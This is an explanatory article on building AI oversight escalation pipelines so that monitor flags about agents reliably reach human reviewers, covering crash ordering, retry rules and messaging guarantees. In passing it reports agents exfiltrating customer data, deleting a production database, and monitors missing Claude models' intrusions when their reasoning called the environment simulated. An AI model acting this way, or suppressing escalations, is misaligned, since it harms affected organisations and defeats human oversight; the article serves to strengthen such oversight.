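# At-Least-Once Delivery of Escalations in AI Oversight Pipelines

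## What an escalation pipeline does and how a flag gets lost

An escalation pipeline is the software that carries an automated monitor's alerts about an AI agent to a person who can act on them. The agent is typically a language model that runs commands, edits files or moves money with little supervision. The monitor, often also a language model, evaluates each of the agent's actions. Companies use monitors because agents take far more actions than people can check. The monitor's judgement has no effect by itself, so if an alert is lost before it reaches a person, the company is no safer than it would be without a monitor, and it wrongly believes that somebody is watching.

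At-least-once delivery is an old rule from messaging software. The sender keeps sending a message until the receiver confirms it, even if that occasionally creates duplicates. When the rule is applied to alerts about AI agents, a crash or network fault may duplicate an alert but will never lose one.

Such pipelines are already in use. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) follows the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger pipeline that covers training and evaluation runs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything concerning to automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a critical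 security boundary has likely been breached, the safety, security and research teams are paged. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule depends on the page arriving, because teams that don't know about a flag have no reason to pause the activity.

### From an action to a closed flag

Suppose a coding agent, asked to tidy up a test environment, copies a table of customers to a server outside the company. The software that runs the agent sends a description of this action to the monitor, which returns a verdict of clear or suspicious. A suspicious verdict on one identified action is called a flag, and the monitor returns one here. The pipeline gives the flag a permanent identifier, the flag ID, and writes it to a durable record, which survives a crash of the process or machine that wrote it. A sender then passes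 a notification to a paging service, which sends an automatic reply that it has taken over the message. This automatic reply is called acceptance.

Some time later, the on-call engineer's phone buzzes and she presses a button to accept the flag. Until this acknowledgement, the company doesn't know that a person is involved. The engineer, who is now the reviewer, reads the logs, revokes the agent's access and closes the flag under her own name. Escalation is the whole process of getting the flag to someone who takes responsibility for it.

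The flag can get lost at any of these handovers. If an operator restarts the monitor to install an update while the verdict exists only in memory, the verdict is lost. The notification may leave the sender and never reach the paging service, or the paging service may accept it and call a phone that is switched off. In each case, every component's log can show no errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which instrumentation can record component failures and still miss failures at the boundaries between components.

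Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They planted errors in synthetic audit documents and ran an early-stage agent system over them 220 times. Known defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the planted errors so well that the monitors could not tell the altered documents from clean ones. The study tested the agent system, not the path that alerts people, but that path is also assembled from parts and could have similar defects.

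### The running example

The calculations from here on use illustrative figures for an invented company, and anyone designing a real pipeline would need to substitute their own. The company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, and its monitor flags 1 in 1,000 of them, or 200 a day and 73,000 a year. One flag in 20 is severe, or ten a day. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, severe or not.

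In the running example, a person reviews every flag. At five minutes each, 200 flags a day take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Some companies would filter more strictly before involving a person. The triage rules that Boston and colleagues tested sent 243 findings to human investigation and 10,210 to automated tracking, so people saw about 2 percent of them.

### What delay does to oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The loop needs cues to start it, and they warn that monitoring suffers when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". Their framework draws on earlier research from several disciplines but does not measure how much a given delay weakens oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the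 Loop*, explain that fragmentation is so common with agents because the details of a run are dense, appear quickly and sit in many components that can change or disappear. A reviewer who gets an alert an hour late may therefore find some of the evidence gone.

Incident reports suggest how little time there can be to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those 60 involved agents working with high autonomy. In 42 incidents (the categories can overlap), an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records, and the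 log entry appeared only after the data had left. The counts cover only incidents that reached two public databases, so they do not measure how common such failures are. Most of the incidents did not result from a lost alert, so they are better evidence about the time available to intervene than about escalation pipelines.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, turns the time limit into a condition. Escalation is ineffective if the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the period in which someone can still reverse the action. The framework treats reviewers as servers in a queue, with flags arriving at random and reviews taking a random length of time. In the running example flags arrive at a rate λ of 8.33 an hour, and one reviewer can handle μ = 12 an hour. With one reviewer always on duty, that reviewer is busy a fraction ρ = λ/μ = 0.69 of the time, and the average wait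 before a review begins is

ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.69 / 3.67 hours, or about 11 minutes.

A second reviewer on duty cuts the wait to around 40 seconds. An eleven-minute wait may be fine for a wrongly changed setting, but even 40 seconds would have been too long to save the database. Only stopping the agent beforehand could have helped there. A lost flag never reaches a reviewer, so adding staff can't bring its wait within the limit.

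### The faults a pipeline has to survive

The design has to handle four ordinary faults. A process can crash between two steps, such as after recording a flag but before sending the notification. (An outbox, a table of messages still to be sent, is meant to close that gap.) A message can be lost in transit, and so can the confirmation sent back. Finally, a component can run so slowly that others treat it as failed, then recover and finish what it was doing.

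We also assume that the durable record survives and that every outage eventually ends, because no method can deliver anything over a permanently broken connection.

An agent that can write to the alert path could cause any of these failures on purpose, so the path must run under credentials the agent lacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into agent systems, calls for the same separation, in which the agent cannot generate, suppress or route around an escalation.

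A sender cannot distinguish a lost message from a lost confirmation. Suppose it passes an alert to the paging service at 02:10:00 and waits ten seconds for a reply. It gets no reply if the network drops the alert, or if the alert arrives and the phone rings but the network drops the confirmation. It also gets no reply within the ten seconds if the paging service is overloaded and will not answer until 02:10:30. *ERSS 02 Protocols*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, concludes that the sender does not know whether the receiver took the requested action.

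Waiting longer helps a little when the service is slow, but it delays the second attempt when the alert really has been lost. The sender still has to guess which has happened, because a timeout can expire when the other system is merely slow, according to a book chapter published by Manning. Confirming the confirmation doesn't help either, since the last message in any such chain can also be lost, a difficulty that formal impossibility results make precise. The sender can only choose between trying again and giving up.

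| What happened | The sender tries again | The sender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the alert | The reviewer gets one alert | Nobody learns of the flag |
| The network lost the confirmation | The reviewer gets two alerts | The reviewer gets one alert |
| The paging service was slow | The reviewer gets two alerts | The reviewer gets one alert, late |

### A repeated alert and a missing one

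If the sender gives up, delivery is at-most-once, meaning that the sender never repeats a message and the message may be lost. oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, gives sensor readings as a suitable use, because losing one hardly matters when the next will follow soon. This doesn't hold for flags, because the next flag concerns a different action and can't replace the lost one.

At-least-once delivery means resending a message until a confirmation arrives. A parent who texts "home yet?" every ten minutes until a teenager answers is doing this, and the teenager may find several copies of the text. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2017), a messaging standard, offers at-least-once delivery as a setting under which messages will arrive but duplicates can occur.

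How much a duplicate matters depends on what the receiver does with it. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, pressing a lift's call button again does not bring a second lift. Jena, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, raises the same issue for web requests, where a timed-out request to create something may or may not be safe to retry. In an alert pipeline, recording a flag under its flag ID can be idempotent, but ringing a phone cannot, because the second ring wakes the reviewer again.

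A silent loss occurs when no reviewer sees a flag and no part of the system reports it as undelivered. It is like a letter that slips behind the radiator after the postman delivers it. The sender assumes it arrived, and the recipient has no reason to look for it.

Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of notifications in the running example. If it repeats them, reviewers get two extra alerts a day, which take at most ten minutes to handle even if reviewers miss the matching flag IDs and work through each repeat in full. If it loses them, two flags vanish each day, or 730 a year, and 36 or 37 of those are severe. The losses would be hard to notice in the daily totals. If flags arrive independently, a count that averages 200 typically varies by about 14 in either direction (the square root of 200), so a count of 198 would not be unusual.

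Repeated alerts can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every escalation uses up some of a reviewer's attention, and that a policy which escalates more can end up less safe. Reviewers would soon ignore a pipeline that alerted them five times for every flag. Repeats are still preferable when the sender cannot know whether an alert arrived, because a reviewer can complain about a repeat and an engineer can then fix the problem, but nobody knows to complain about an alert they never got.

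### The requirement

The pipeline must therefore keep sending each flag until a named person closes it.

"Still sending" means that a durable record of the flag exists and another attempt is scheduled. A flag does not meet this condition if the paging service has accepted it and no further attempt is scheduled, or if the sender gave up after five tries. An acknowledgement can pause the paging for a while, but the next attempt must stay scheduled until somebody closes the flag, because the reviewer may acknowledge the page and fall asleep again.

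The name makes somebody answerable for the decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* records each approval against a named person so that others can trace a reflexive approval to whoever gave it. It also concedes that the quality of the person's evaluation lies outside the design. Likewise, the condition here can keep a flag in front of a reviewer but cannot make the reviewer think about it.

The condition applies from the moment the monitor reaches a verdict, so a crash after the verdict but before the durable record breaks it. It does not cover actions on which the monitor never reached a verdict. For recorded flags, the check is to list those with no closure and no attempt due, and the list should be empty. The list will not include flags lost before the pipeline recorded them.

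## Why exactly-once delivery is not available, and what is sold under that name

With at-least-once delivery, a reviewer will sometimes get the same alert twice. Several messaging products advertise exactly-once delivery, which most engineers would prefer, but none of them can guarantee it all the way to a reviewer's phone. A program that crashes may restart with no record of whether it already rang the phone.

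### What a receiver knows after a crash

In *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment*, Lampson (1993) considers how to deliver messages in order, exactly once, and with a confirmation for each. He finds that exactly-once delivery and confirmation have high overhead on an unreliable network, because the receiver has to update a durable record every time a message arrives.

Suppose a program receives alerts and phones the on-call engineer. It calls her about a flag, crashes before it can confirm to the sender, and restarts. The sender has received no confirmation, so it sends the alert again, and the program must either call or discard the alert. If the first call changed nothing on disk, the program restarts in the same state as if it had crashed before calling, so it does the same thing in both cases. If it calls, the engineer may get a second call about the same flag. If it discards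 the alert, nobody hears about the flag when the crash came before the call.

A designer who wants to avoid a disk write for every message must choose between repeating some messages and losing some. Lampson makes an exception for idempotent messages, whose repeats are harmless, but he considers them rare.

A disk write doesn't fully solve the problem when the effect happens elsewhere. The program still has to ring the phone and confirm the alert, and it can crash between the two. If it confirms first and then crashes, the sender marks the alert as delivered and no phone rings, which is at-most-once delivery. If it rings the phone first and then crashes, the sender resends the alert and the phone rings twice, which is at-least-once delivery.

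Programmers face the same choice with Apache Kafka, a widely used system that keeps messages in an ordered log. A program reading the log saves its position so that a replacement can resume from there. If it saves the position before processing a batch and then crashes, the replacement skips any unprocessed messages in that batch. If it saves the position afterwards, the replacement may process some messages again.

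The chapter published by Manning recommends recording a message's identifier and applying its effect in one database transaction, so that after a crash either both are saved or neither is. This works when the effect is itself a change to the database, such as adding a flag to a list of open cases. It doesn't work for a phone call, because rolling back the transaction doesn't cancel a call that has already been placed.

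### What the impossibility proofs cover

People who call exactly-once delivery impossible often cite the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack unless he knows the second agrees. The second sends his agreement but won't attack unless he knows it arrived, so each confirmation needs another.

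No fixed exchange of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose one could. It would have to work even if the enemy captured the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't tell whether the message arrived, so he attacks in either case, and the other general must then attack even without the message. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would also work. By the same reasoning, the generals can drop every remaining message and coordinate an attack without communicating at all, which is absurd.

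Garret (2024), in *Yes, you can have exactly-once delivery*, argues that this proof has nothing to do with exactly-once delivery. The proof does concern a harder task, because the generals must act together, each certain of the other, whereas a reviewer can revoke an agent's access without knowing whether the pipeline received her acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement was lost, she gets another alert and presses the button again. A receiver can also discard a repeated message without the sender's agreement. The proof does show that further rounds of confirmation will never remove the sender's doubt.

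Lynch, Mansour and Fekete (1988), in *The Data Link Layer*, proved a result that is closer to the problem of alerts. They consider two computers joined by a link that can lose packets, and a crash resets a computer's memory to its starting values. They ask for very little. A message must not arrive twice, it must not arrive unless somebody sent it, and it must eventually arrive if the sender sent it after its last crash or link failure. No protocol whose memory is wiped by crashes can meet even these conditions, including on a link that keeps packets in order. (The theorem covers protocols that handle all messages alike whatever their contents, as most do.)

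The proof compares two histories. Well-timed crashes bring each machine to an equivalent internal state in both histories, although every message has arrived in one and a message is still missing in the other. The protocol must eventually deliver the missing message. Because equivalent states lead to equivalent behaviour, it also delivers a message in the history where none is outstanding.

In *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*, Varghese and Jayaram explain how such a protocol can fail. After a series of crashes, the link may still hold earlier packets, including old confirmations. A sender that has lost its state can mistake an old confirmation for a new one and conclude that its message arrived when the link had dropped it. In an escalation pipeline, the escalation would be lost without the sender detecting it.

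Varghese and Jayaram also describe ways to avoid the problem. The computers can keep some memory that survives crashes. If packets have a known maximum lifetime, a restarted computer can wait for the old ones to expire. It can also pick a random number at each restart, so that old packets are unlikely to match.

The theorem doesn't apply to protocols with memory that survives a crash, and Lynch and colleagues note that one known protocol needs only a single bit of it. Lampson needs a write for every message because his goal includes delivering messages sent before the sender's last crash, which the theorem's conditions don't promise. An escalation pipeline must not lose the flags it was handling when it crashed, so it needs a durable record of every flag.

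### The dispute over "delivery"

A post on the software blog Brave New Geek argues that exactly-once delivery is impossible, starting from the fact that a sender cannot tell a lost message from a lost confirmation. It says vendors who promise exactly-once delivery are either lying or don't understand distributed systems. According to the post, engineers get the same effect in practice by "faking it", either by making messages idempotent or by removing duplicates.

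The post also cites the FLP theorem, named after its authors' initials, which is about processes that must agree on a decision when one of them may crash. A commenter correctly objected that FLP assumes links never lose messages, so FLP can't be the reason a lossy network rules out exactly-once delivery.

Garret starts from the same mechanism but concludes that exactly-once delivery is possible. If a sender can deliver a message at least once, the receiver can keep a list of what has arrived and discard repeats, so that each remaining message has been delivered exactly once.

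Both sides would build the same system, but they disagree about where delivery takes place. A reader of Garret's post gives the example of someone who sends a letter about a meeting, gets no reply, and posts a second copy. The recipient already has the meeting in his calendar and throws the copy out. The reader counts two deliveries and one appointment. Garret adds a secretary who opens the mail and discards the second letter before it reaches the recipient's desk, and counts one delivery because only one letter reached the desk.

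Garret assumes a reliable secretary. Suppose she enters each letter in a register as it arrives, and one morning she falls ill after entering a letter but before taking it to the desk. When the second copy comes, her stand-in finds the entry and throws the copy away, so the letter never reaches the desk. An alert is lost in the same way when a program confirms it and then crashes before ringing the phone. Garret himself says exactly-once delivery is almost certainly not what people want for anything mission-critical, because so much can go wrong after delivery.

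In *Exactly-once message delivery*, Pobiega prefers to talk about processing rather than delivery. He counts a message as processed when all the side effects of handling it are durably saved. By this definition exactly-once processing is possible, but a message broker, the service that passes messages between programs, can't achieve it unless the receiving program takes part.

Brooker, in *Exactly-Once Delivery May Not Be What You Want*, agrees that most people want exactly-once processing, but suspects that no general solution exists for every kind of side effect. He describes a pizzeria that sometimes bakes an order twice because a worker left halfway through. The driver checks the order number with the customer at the door and takes the second pizza away if that order has already come. A flag ID can catch a duplicate entry in a list of cases in the same way, but a duplicate phone call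 wakes the engineer before anyone can check the ID.

### What Kafka, SQS and Pub/Sub guarantee

Confluent, a company founded by Kafka's creators, announced Kafka's exactly-once feature in *Exactly-Once Semantics Are Possible*. In the simpler of the feature's two mechanisms, the server gives each sending program an ID, the program numbers its messages, and the server drops any message whose number it has already stored. According to Apache Kafka's *KIP 854 Separate configuration for producer ID expiry*, this covers one partition (one of the parallel logs that make up a topic) during one session of the sending program. If the program restarts and sends an alert again, the server may store it twice. The server also deletes an idle sender's ID after one day by default, according to Conduktor's *producer.id.expiration.ms*, a listing of Kafka settings.

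Transactions are a stronger mechanism, letting a program read messages from one Kafka topic, write its results to another and save its reading position as a single unit. If the program crashes halfway, Kafka cancels the whole transaction, and the replacement starts again from the old position. Programs that read the results must be configured to read only committed messages, because by default they also see messages from cancelled transactions. Conduktor's *transaction.max.timeout.ms* lists a default limit of 15 minutes on the transaction timeout a sender can request, and an administrator can raise that limit.

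Apache Kafka's exactly-once guarantee covers reading, processing and writing within Kafka. For other destinations, Kafka's documentation says that exactly-once delivery generally requires support from the destination system. For example, a file store can save the reading position together with the output, so that it updates both or neither. Without such an arrangement, Kafka provides at-least-once delivery by default.

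Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS) offers FIFO ("first in, first out") queues, which preserve the order of messages. AWS promises in *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* that resending a message to one of these queues within five minutes will not create a duplicate. The queue identifies the copy by its deduplication ID. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon SQS message deduplication ID*, the queue accepts the copy but doesn't deliver it, even if a program has already received and deleted the original.

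After five minutes the queue treats a resent copy as a new message. AWS's *Outage recovery scenarios in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a device in a car that loses its mobile connection before it gets a confirmation, and creates a duplicate by resending the message later. Duplicates can also arise when a program reads a message. The queue hides the message from other programs for a limited time, and if the first program hasn't finished by then, another can process it too.

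The five-minute window can also suppress a repeat that the pipeline needs. Suppose a pipeline uses the flag ID as the deduplication ID, and the program that rings phones deletes an alert from the queue, then crashes before ringing anyone. If the pipeline sends the alert again three minutes later, SQS reports success but doesn't deliver it.

Google's Pub/Sub has the most explicit guarantee of the three. According to Google Cloud's *Exactly-once delivery*, the service won't deliver a message again once a program has successfully confirmed it, or while the deadline for confirming it is still running. The default deadline is 60 seconds, and one extension can add up to 600 seconds. If the deadline passes, Pub/Sub sends the message again, and Google counts this as correct behaviour. The guarantee holds only if the receiving programs connect in the same region. It also doesn't cover duplicates created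 during publishing, for example when a publisher retries and its message gets a new ID. Google warns that the feature makes delivery significantly slower.

In the running example with one reviewer on duty, a flag waits 11 minutes on average and then takes five minutes to review. A program that held the Pub/Sub message until the reviewer closed the flag would have to extend the acknowledgement deadline at least twice for an average flag. If it missed an extension, the reviewer could get a second alert for the same flag.

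Pub/Sub's exactly-once feature is available only to programs that fetch their own messages. Pub/Sub can also push messages to a program, which confirms each one by replying to the request. Google says it excludes push subscriptions because the program can't tell whether Pub/Sub received its reply, which is the same lost-confirmation problem.

None of the three guarantees covers the phone call to the engineer. A program takes an alert from the queue, requests a call through the paging service, and then confirms the alert to the queue. If the program crashes after requesting the call but before confirming the alert, the queue gives the alert to a replacement program, which requests another call. This does not violate the queue's guarantee, because the queue has no record of the first call.

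### When to send an unconfirmed alert again

Since some repeats are unavoidable, the sender needs a rule for when to resend an alert. Suppose it has sent an alert once and received no confirmation. Let q be the chance that the first copy was lost, L the harm from a missed alert and D the harm from a duplicate, both measured in minutes of staff time.

If the sender gives up, it misses the flag with probability q, so the expected cost is qL. If it sends another copy and that copy arrives, nobody misses the flag, but with probability 1 − q the reviewer already had the first copy and now has a duplicate. The expected cost is then (1 − q)D. The sender should therefore try again if

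qL > (1 − q)D.

The rule stays the same if the second copy may also get lost. Suppose that happens with probability r, whatever happened to the first copy. Sending again then prevents a missed flag with probability q(1 − r) and creates a duplicate with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). Both probabilities contain the factor 1 − r, so it cancels when the two are compared.

With q = 0.1 and D = 5 minutes, retrying is worthwhile once L exceeds 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 45 minutes. In the running example, one flag in 20 is severe. Even if missing any of the other 19 did no harm, the average loss would exceed 45 minutes once a missed severe flag caused more than 15 hours of work. An agent that copies a customer table to an outside server could easily cause a company that much work.

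The value of q is the share of unconfirmed alerts that were lost. It is easy to underestimate because it can be much higher than the share of all alerts that are lost. Suppose the network loses 1 percent of alerts and 1 percent of confirmations, and nothing is ever slow. About half of all missing confirmations then come from lost alerts, so q is about 0.5 and retrying is worthwhile once L exceeds about five minutes. A q of 0.1 would fit a paging service that is often slow, where nine in ten missing confirmations are for alerts that did arrive.

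If losses are independent, applying the rule repeatedly can lead the sender to stop after a few attempts. Suppose two copies have gone unconfirmed and each had a 0.1 chance of being lost. The chance that both were lost is 0.01, so a third copy would be worth sending only if L exceeded 495 minutes, or a little over eight hours. But losses are often not independent. A wrong phone number will lose every copy, and so will an outage that outlasts the attempts.

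A reviewer's silence is also informative. The queue model used earlier for waiting times gives the chance that a review starts more than t hours after the alert arrives as

ρ e^(−(μ − λ)t),

which is about 1.8 percent for one hour and 0.05 percent for two. Suppose the network loses 1 percent of alerts and the reviewer acknowledges each flag when she starts on it. If nobody has acknowledged a flag after an hour, the chance that its alert was lost is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.018), or about 36 percent. After two hours it is about 96 percent, and another copy pays if missing the flag would cost more than 15 seconds of anyone's time. The pipeline should therefore keep trying until a person responds, although it can space out its attempts.

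### When losing a message is the better choice

Lampson prefers the opposite policy for messages in general. He calls losing a message "usually the lesser of two evils" when repeating it would do harm. Many messages are requests for a computer to do something, and doing it twice can be worse than not doing it at all. A bank customer can retry a transfer that fails, but has to get money back if the transfer goes through twice.

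Lampson's version of at-most-once delivery also notifies the sender when a message may have been lost, though the message may have arrived after all. When a sender of alerts gets such a notice, the re-send rule applies, and for most flags the sender should send another copy.

Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* describes a similar choice at Google, for the service that starts its scheduled jobs. (Cron is the standard Unix program for running jobs at set times.) If a machine fails while starting a job, its replacement may be unable to determine whether the job started. Google generally prefers to risk skipping a job than to risk starting it twice. Davidovič gives the example of a newsletter. The owner can send a skipped newsletter later, but nobody can take back a second copy that has already gone out to a long mailing list.

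Davidovič doesn't claim that this suits every job. It may not matter if a clean-up job that runs every five minutes is skipped once, but a monthly payroll job should not be skipped. Google's policy also depends on job owners, whom he urges to monitor their jobs and handle skipped runs as each job requires.

A missing alert is harder to notice than a missed scheduled job. The owner of a payroll job knows that it should run on the last day of the month and can notice when it hasn't. Flags have no schedule, so a reviewer who gets no alert at 02:10 has no reason to think one was due. A repeated alert also does much less harm than a repeated job such as a newsletter, because it takes one reviewer a few minutes, while the newsletter goes to thousands of people.

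This holds as long as the alert only informs somebody. If the message also makes a program reverse a payment or restore a database from a backup, a repeat could do real damage, and Google's reasoning applies to that action. The pipeline should then separate the action from the alert, so that it can repeat the alert without repeating the action.

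## In what order to record, notify and mark as sent

A pipeline can repeat an alert after a crash only if it still has a record of the flag to work from. Whether it does depends on the order in which it records the flag durably, sends the notification, and marks the flag as sent, usually by filling in a field on the record. The order makes a difference only when the process crashes partway through; otherwise, each flag produces one alert.

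Recording a flag and sending its notification are two separate writes, which creates what software engineers call the dual-write problem. arc42, a collection of guidance on software architecture, describes a service that updates its database and then publishes an event about the update. No transaction covers both writes, so a crash between them can lose the event or leave a "ghost" event, meaning an event for a change that the database never kept.

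### Crashing the process in every gap

A program can't mark a record as sent before the record exists, so only three of the six orders of recording, notifying and marking are possible. Two other designs are common. In one, the program records the flag and sends the notification, but nothing reads the record again. In the other, the program starts recording and notifying simultaneously to save time.

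The retry process is a separate program that checks once a minute for flags that are recorded but not marked as sent, and sends their notifications. The table assumes every design has one except the design defined as having none. The table lists one crash point that can lose the flag for each unsafe order, and crashes in both gaps between steps for the safe order.

| Order | Crash point | What the reviewer sees | What the record shows | Does anything retry? |
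|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify, record, mark | After notifying, before recording | One alert with no record behind it, or nothing if the network lost the alert | Nothing | No, there is nothing to retry from |
| Record, notify, and nothing re-reads the record | After recording, before notifying | Nothing | An unsent flag | No |
| Record, mark, notify | After marking, before notifying | Nothing | A sent flag | No, the retry process skips it |
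| Record, notify, mark, with a retry process | After recording, before notifying | One alert, up to a minute late | An unsent flag until the retry | Yes |
| Record, notify, mark, with a retry process | After notifying, before marking | Two alerts | An unsent flag until the retry | Yes |
| Record and notify in parallel | After notifying, before the record is safe on disk | One alert with no record behind it, or nothing if the network lost the alert | Nothing | No, there is nothing to retry from |

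Suppose the pipeline flags the agent that copied a customer table to an outside server, notifies the engineer, and crashes before recording the flag. Her phone may still ring, but she will find nothing when she looks up the flag ID, and could reasonably decide that the alert was a glitch. If she goes back to sleep, the pipeline won't call her again. If the network also loses the notification, no record of the flag remains.

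If nothing re-reads the record, the flag stays in the database as unsent indefinitely. A search for unsent flags would find it, but nobody has a reason to run one.

If the pipeline marks a flag as sent before sending the notification, the record is false, and both the retry process and any engineer who checks for unsent flags will overlook it. Programmers sometimes mark first for a sensible reason, to stop two copies of the retry process from sending the same flag. A temporary mark such as "sending since 02:10", which expires after a few minutes, also prevents this without recording the flag as sent.

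With the parallel design, the order depends on which operation finishes first. A test may pass a thousand times because the database operation usually finishes first, but the design can still lose a flag when the database is slow.

Recording the flag, then notifying, then marking it as sent is the only order in which, with a retry process, every crash in the table leads to a late or repeated alert rather than a lost one. Once a flag is recorded on disk, it is retried until it is marked, and it is marked only after its notification is confirmed. Both remain true after a crash. arc42 recommends the same order for the outbox, whose relay marks a row only after the message broker has confirmed it.

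The table also covers a sender that times out, since Lampson models a timeout as a crash. If the paging service doesn't reply within ten seconds, the flag stays unmarked and the retry process sends it again.

No order of the three steps helps if the process crashes after the monitor reaches a verdict but before the verdict is recorded. To recover from such a crash, the pipeline must record the action itself before the monitor judges it.

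### The ordering rule

The pipeline should record the duty to notify before it tries to notify, and cancel that duty only after confirmation.

The flag records an event, such as an agent copying a customer table at 02:10. The duty to notify someone is separate information, and recording it in its own field gives the retry process something to look for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, similarly requires escalations to go through a store that registers the pending case, routes a notification to whoever has authority over it, and receives the response.

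When the paging service accepts a notification, that confirms only that the service has received it. The flag is still open, so the step that marks the notification as sent should also record when the next attempt is due.

Databases have long followed the first half of this rule. In write-ahead logging, described in PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the database writes a description of each change to a log on disk before changing its data files. If the machine crashes between the two steps, the database reads the log on restart and makes any missing changes, which Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* calls roll-forward recovery. In an escalation pipeline, the flag record corresponds to the log, and the engineer's phone corresponds to the data files.

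In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray extended the idea to the physical world. He separated actions that a system can undo or redo from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. His examples of real actions involve cash dispensers and aeroplane wings, and a phone call at 02:10 is also a real action. Gray advised deferring real actions until the transaction commits, meaning that its changes have become permanent. Until then, the system only keeps a list of the real actions to perform. After the commit it works through the list, and if it crashes halfway it starts the list again. Each action has a number, so the system can discard any that it has already done.

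Deferring the action matters when a bank dispenses cash, because the transaction might still fail and the bank can't take the notes back. It matters less for alerts, since a ghost alert wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. An escalation pipeline benefits mainly from the list, which a restarted program can read to find what it still has to send.

After a crash, a recovery program can check a database page's version number to see whether a change is already there. A phone keeps no such number, so the safe order, notifying before marking as sent, still produces duplicate notifications.

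All of this relies on the record being as durable as the database reports. According to a guide published by Packt, once PostgreSQL confirms a commit, the data will survive a crash. But 2ndQuadrant, a PostgreSQL company, warns that some disk drives report a successful write when they have only cached the data, so a power failure can destroy it. PostgreSQL also has a setting that lets it confirm a commit before the data reaches the disk. That setting is reasonable for page-view counts, but a pipeline should never use it for flags.

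### The same rule on the receiving side

Each component that takes over an alert also has to follow the rule. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes alerts that the company sends when its monitor flags an agent that a customer has built. Each alert is a webhook, a web request to the customer's server, and contains an alert ID that the customer's software uses to fetch the details.

According to OpenAI's *Webhooks*, OpenAI retries each request for up to 72 hours, at growing intervals, until the server replies with a success code. OpenAI recommends replying quickly and leaving slower work to a background program, because a server that takes more than a few seconds to reply will get the request again.

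A customer who follows this advice could still lose an alert if the server replies and then crashes while the alert ID is only in memory. The server should write the ID to disk before replying, which takes a small fraction of the time allowed.

### What the wrong order costs

Assume that a crash falls in one given gap for 1 flag in 10,000. The invented company's 73,000 flags a year then produce 7.3 such crashes. If the gap lies between recording and notifying, and nothing re-reads the record, about seven flags a year are silent losses. One flag in 20 is severe, so the company loses a severe flag every 2.7 years on average. The chance of losing at least one in a given year is

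1 − e^(−7.3/20), or about 31 percent.

Under the safe order, the same seven crashes produce seven late alerts. If crashes are just as common in the gap between notifying and marking, they add about seven duplicates. At five minutes each, these take reviewers about 37 minutes a year.

Large AI companies have many more flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. At the same crash rate, a pipeline of that size with no retry would lose ten flags a week, or 520 a year. Most of them would never have reached a person anyway. If the crashes strike at random, then about once every four years the pipeline would lose a flag that a person would have read.

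The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is somewhat high for crashes that happen at random times. If the process restarts once a day and the gap lasts a fifth of a second, the chance that a restart hits a given flag's gap is 0.2/86,400, or about 1 in 430,000. The company would then lose one flag every six years. To reach the assumed rate, the gap would have to last almost nine seconds, which could happen if the paging service were so overloaded that the sender had to wait to connect.

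The lower figure would be a good reason not to build a retry process only if crashes were unrelated to flags.

### Crashes that a flag brings with it

Unusual actions are more likely than routine ones to be flagged and to break something. For example, an agent that prints an enormous file can exhaust the memory of the program that handles its flags, and one that fills a shared disk can stop the database from saving anything.

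Even a weak link between severe flags and crashes can greatly increase the number of flags lost. The company has 3,650 severe flags a year. If 1 in 100 of them comes from an action that also crashes the sender between recording and notifying, a pipeline without a retry process silently loses 36 or 37 severe flags a year. That is a hundred times as many as it would lose to random crashes at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

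Gray gives an older example of how much assuming independent failures can overstate a design's reliability. He estimates that a disk fails about once a year and takes an hour to repair. If a system keeps a copy on each of two disks that fail independently, both are down at once about every 3,000 years. His more realistic estimate is 800 years.

Anthropic found a related problem when it checked whether its monitors would have caught incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed one incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor reached the same conclusion. The monitor gave a wrong verdict rather than crashing, but the failure again depended on what the agent was doing.

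Even with the safe order, a flag whose content crashes the sender may crash the retry process a minute later, and every minute after that, while other flags wait behind it. To reduce this risk, the notification should carry only the flag ID and a few fixed fields, with no text written by the agent. OpenAI's webhook similarly carries only an identifier. The sender should also count each attempt in the record before making it, so that a restarted program can detect that three attempts began and none finished. A much simpler program can then send an alert containing only the flag ID. For software that can't repair its own work, Gray similarly suggests sending a human the message "Help, I can't handle this" as a last resort.

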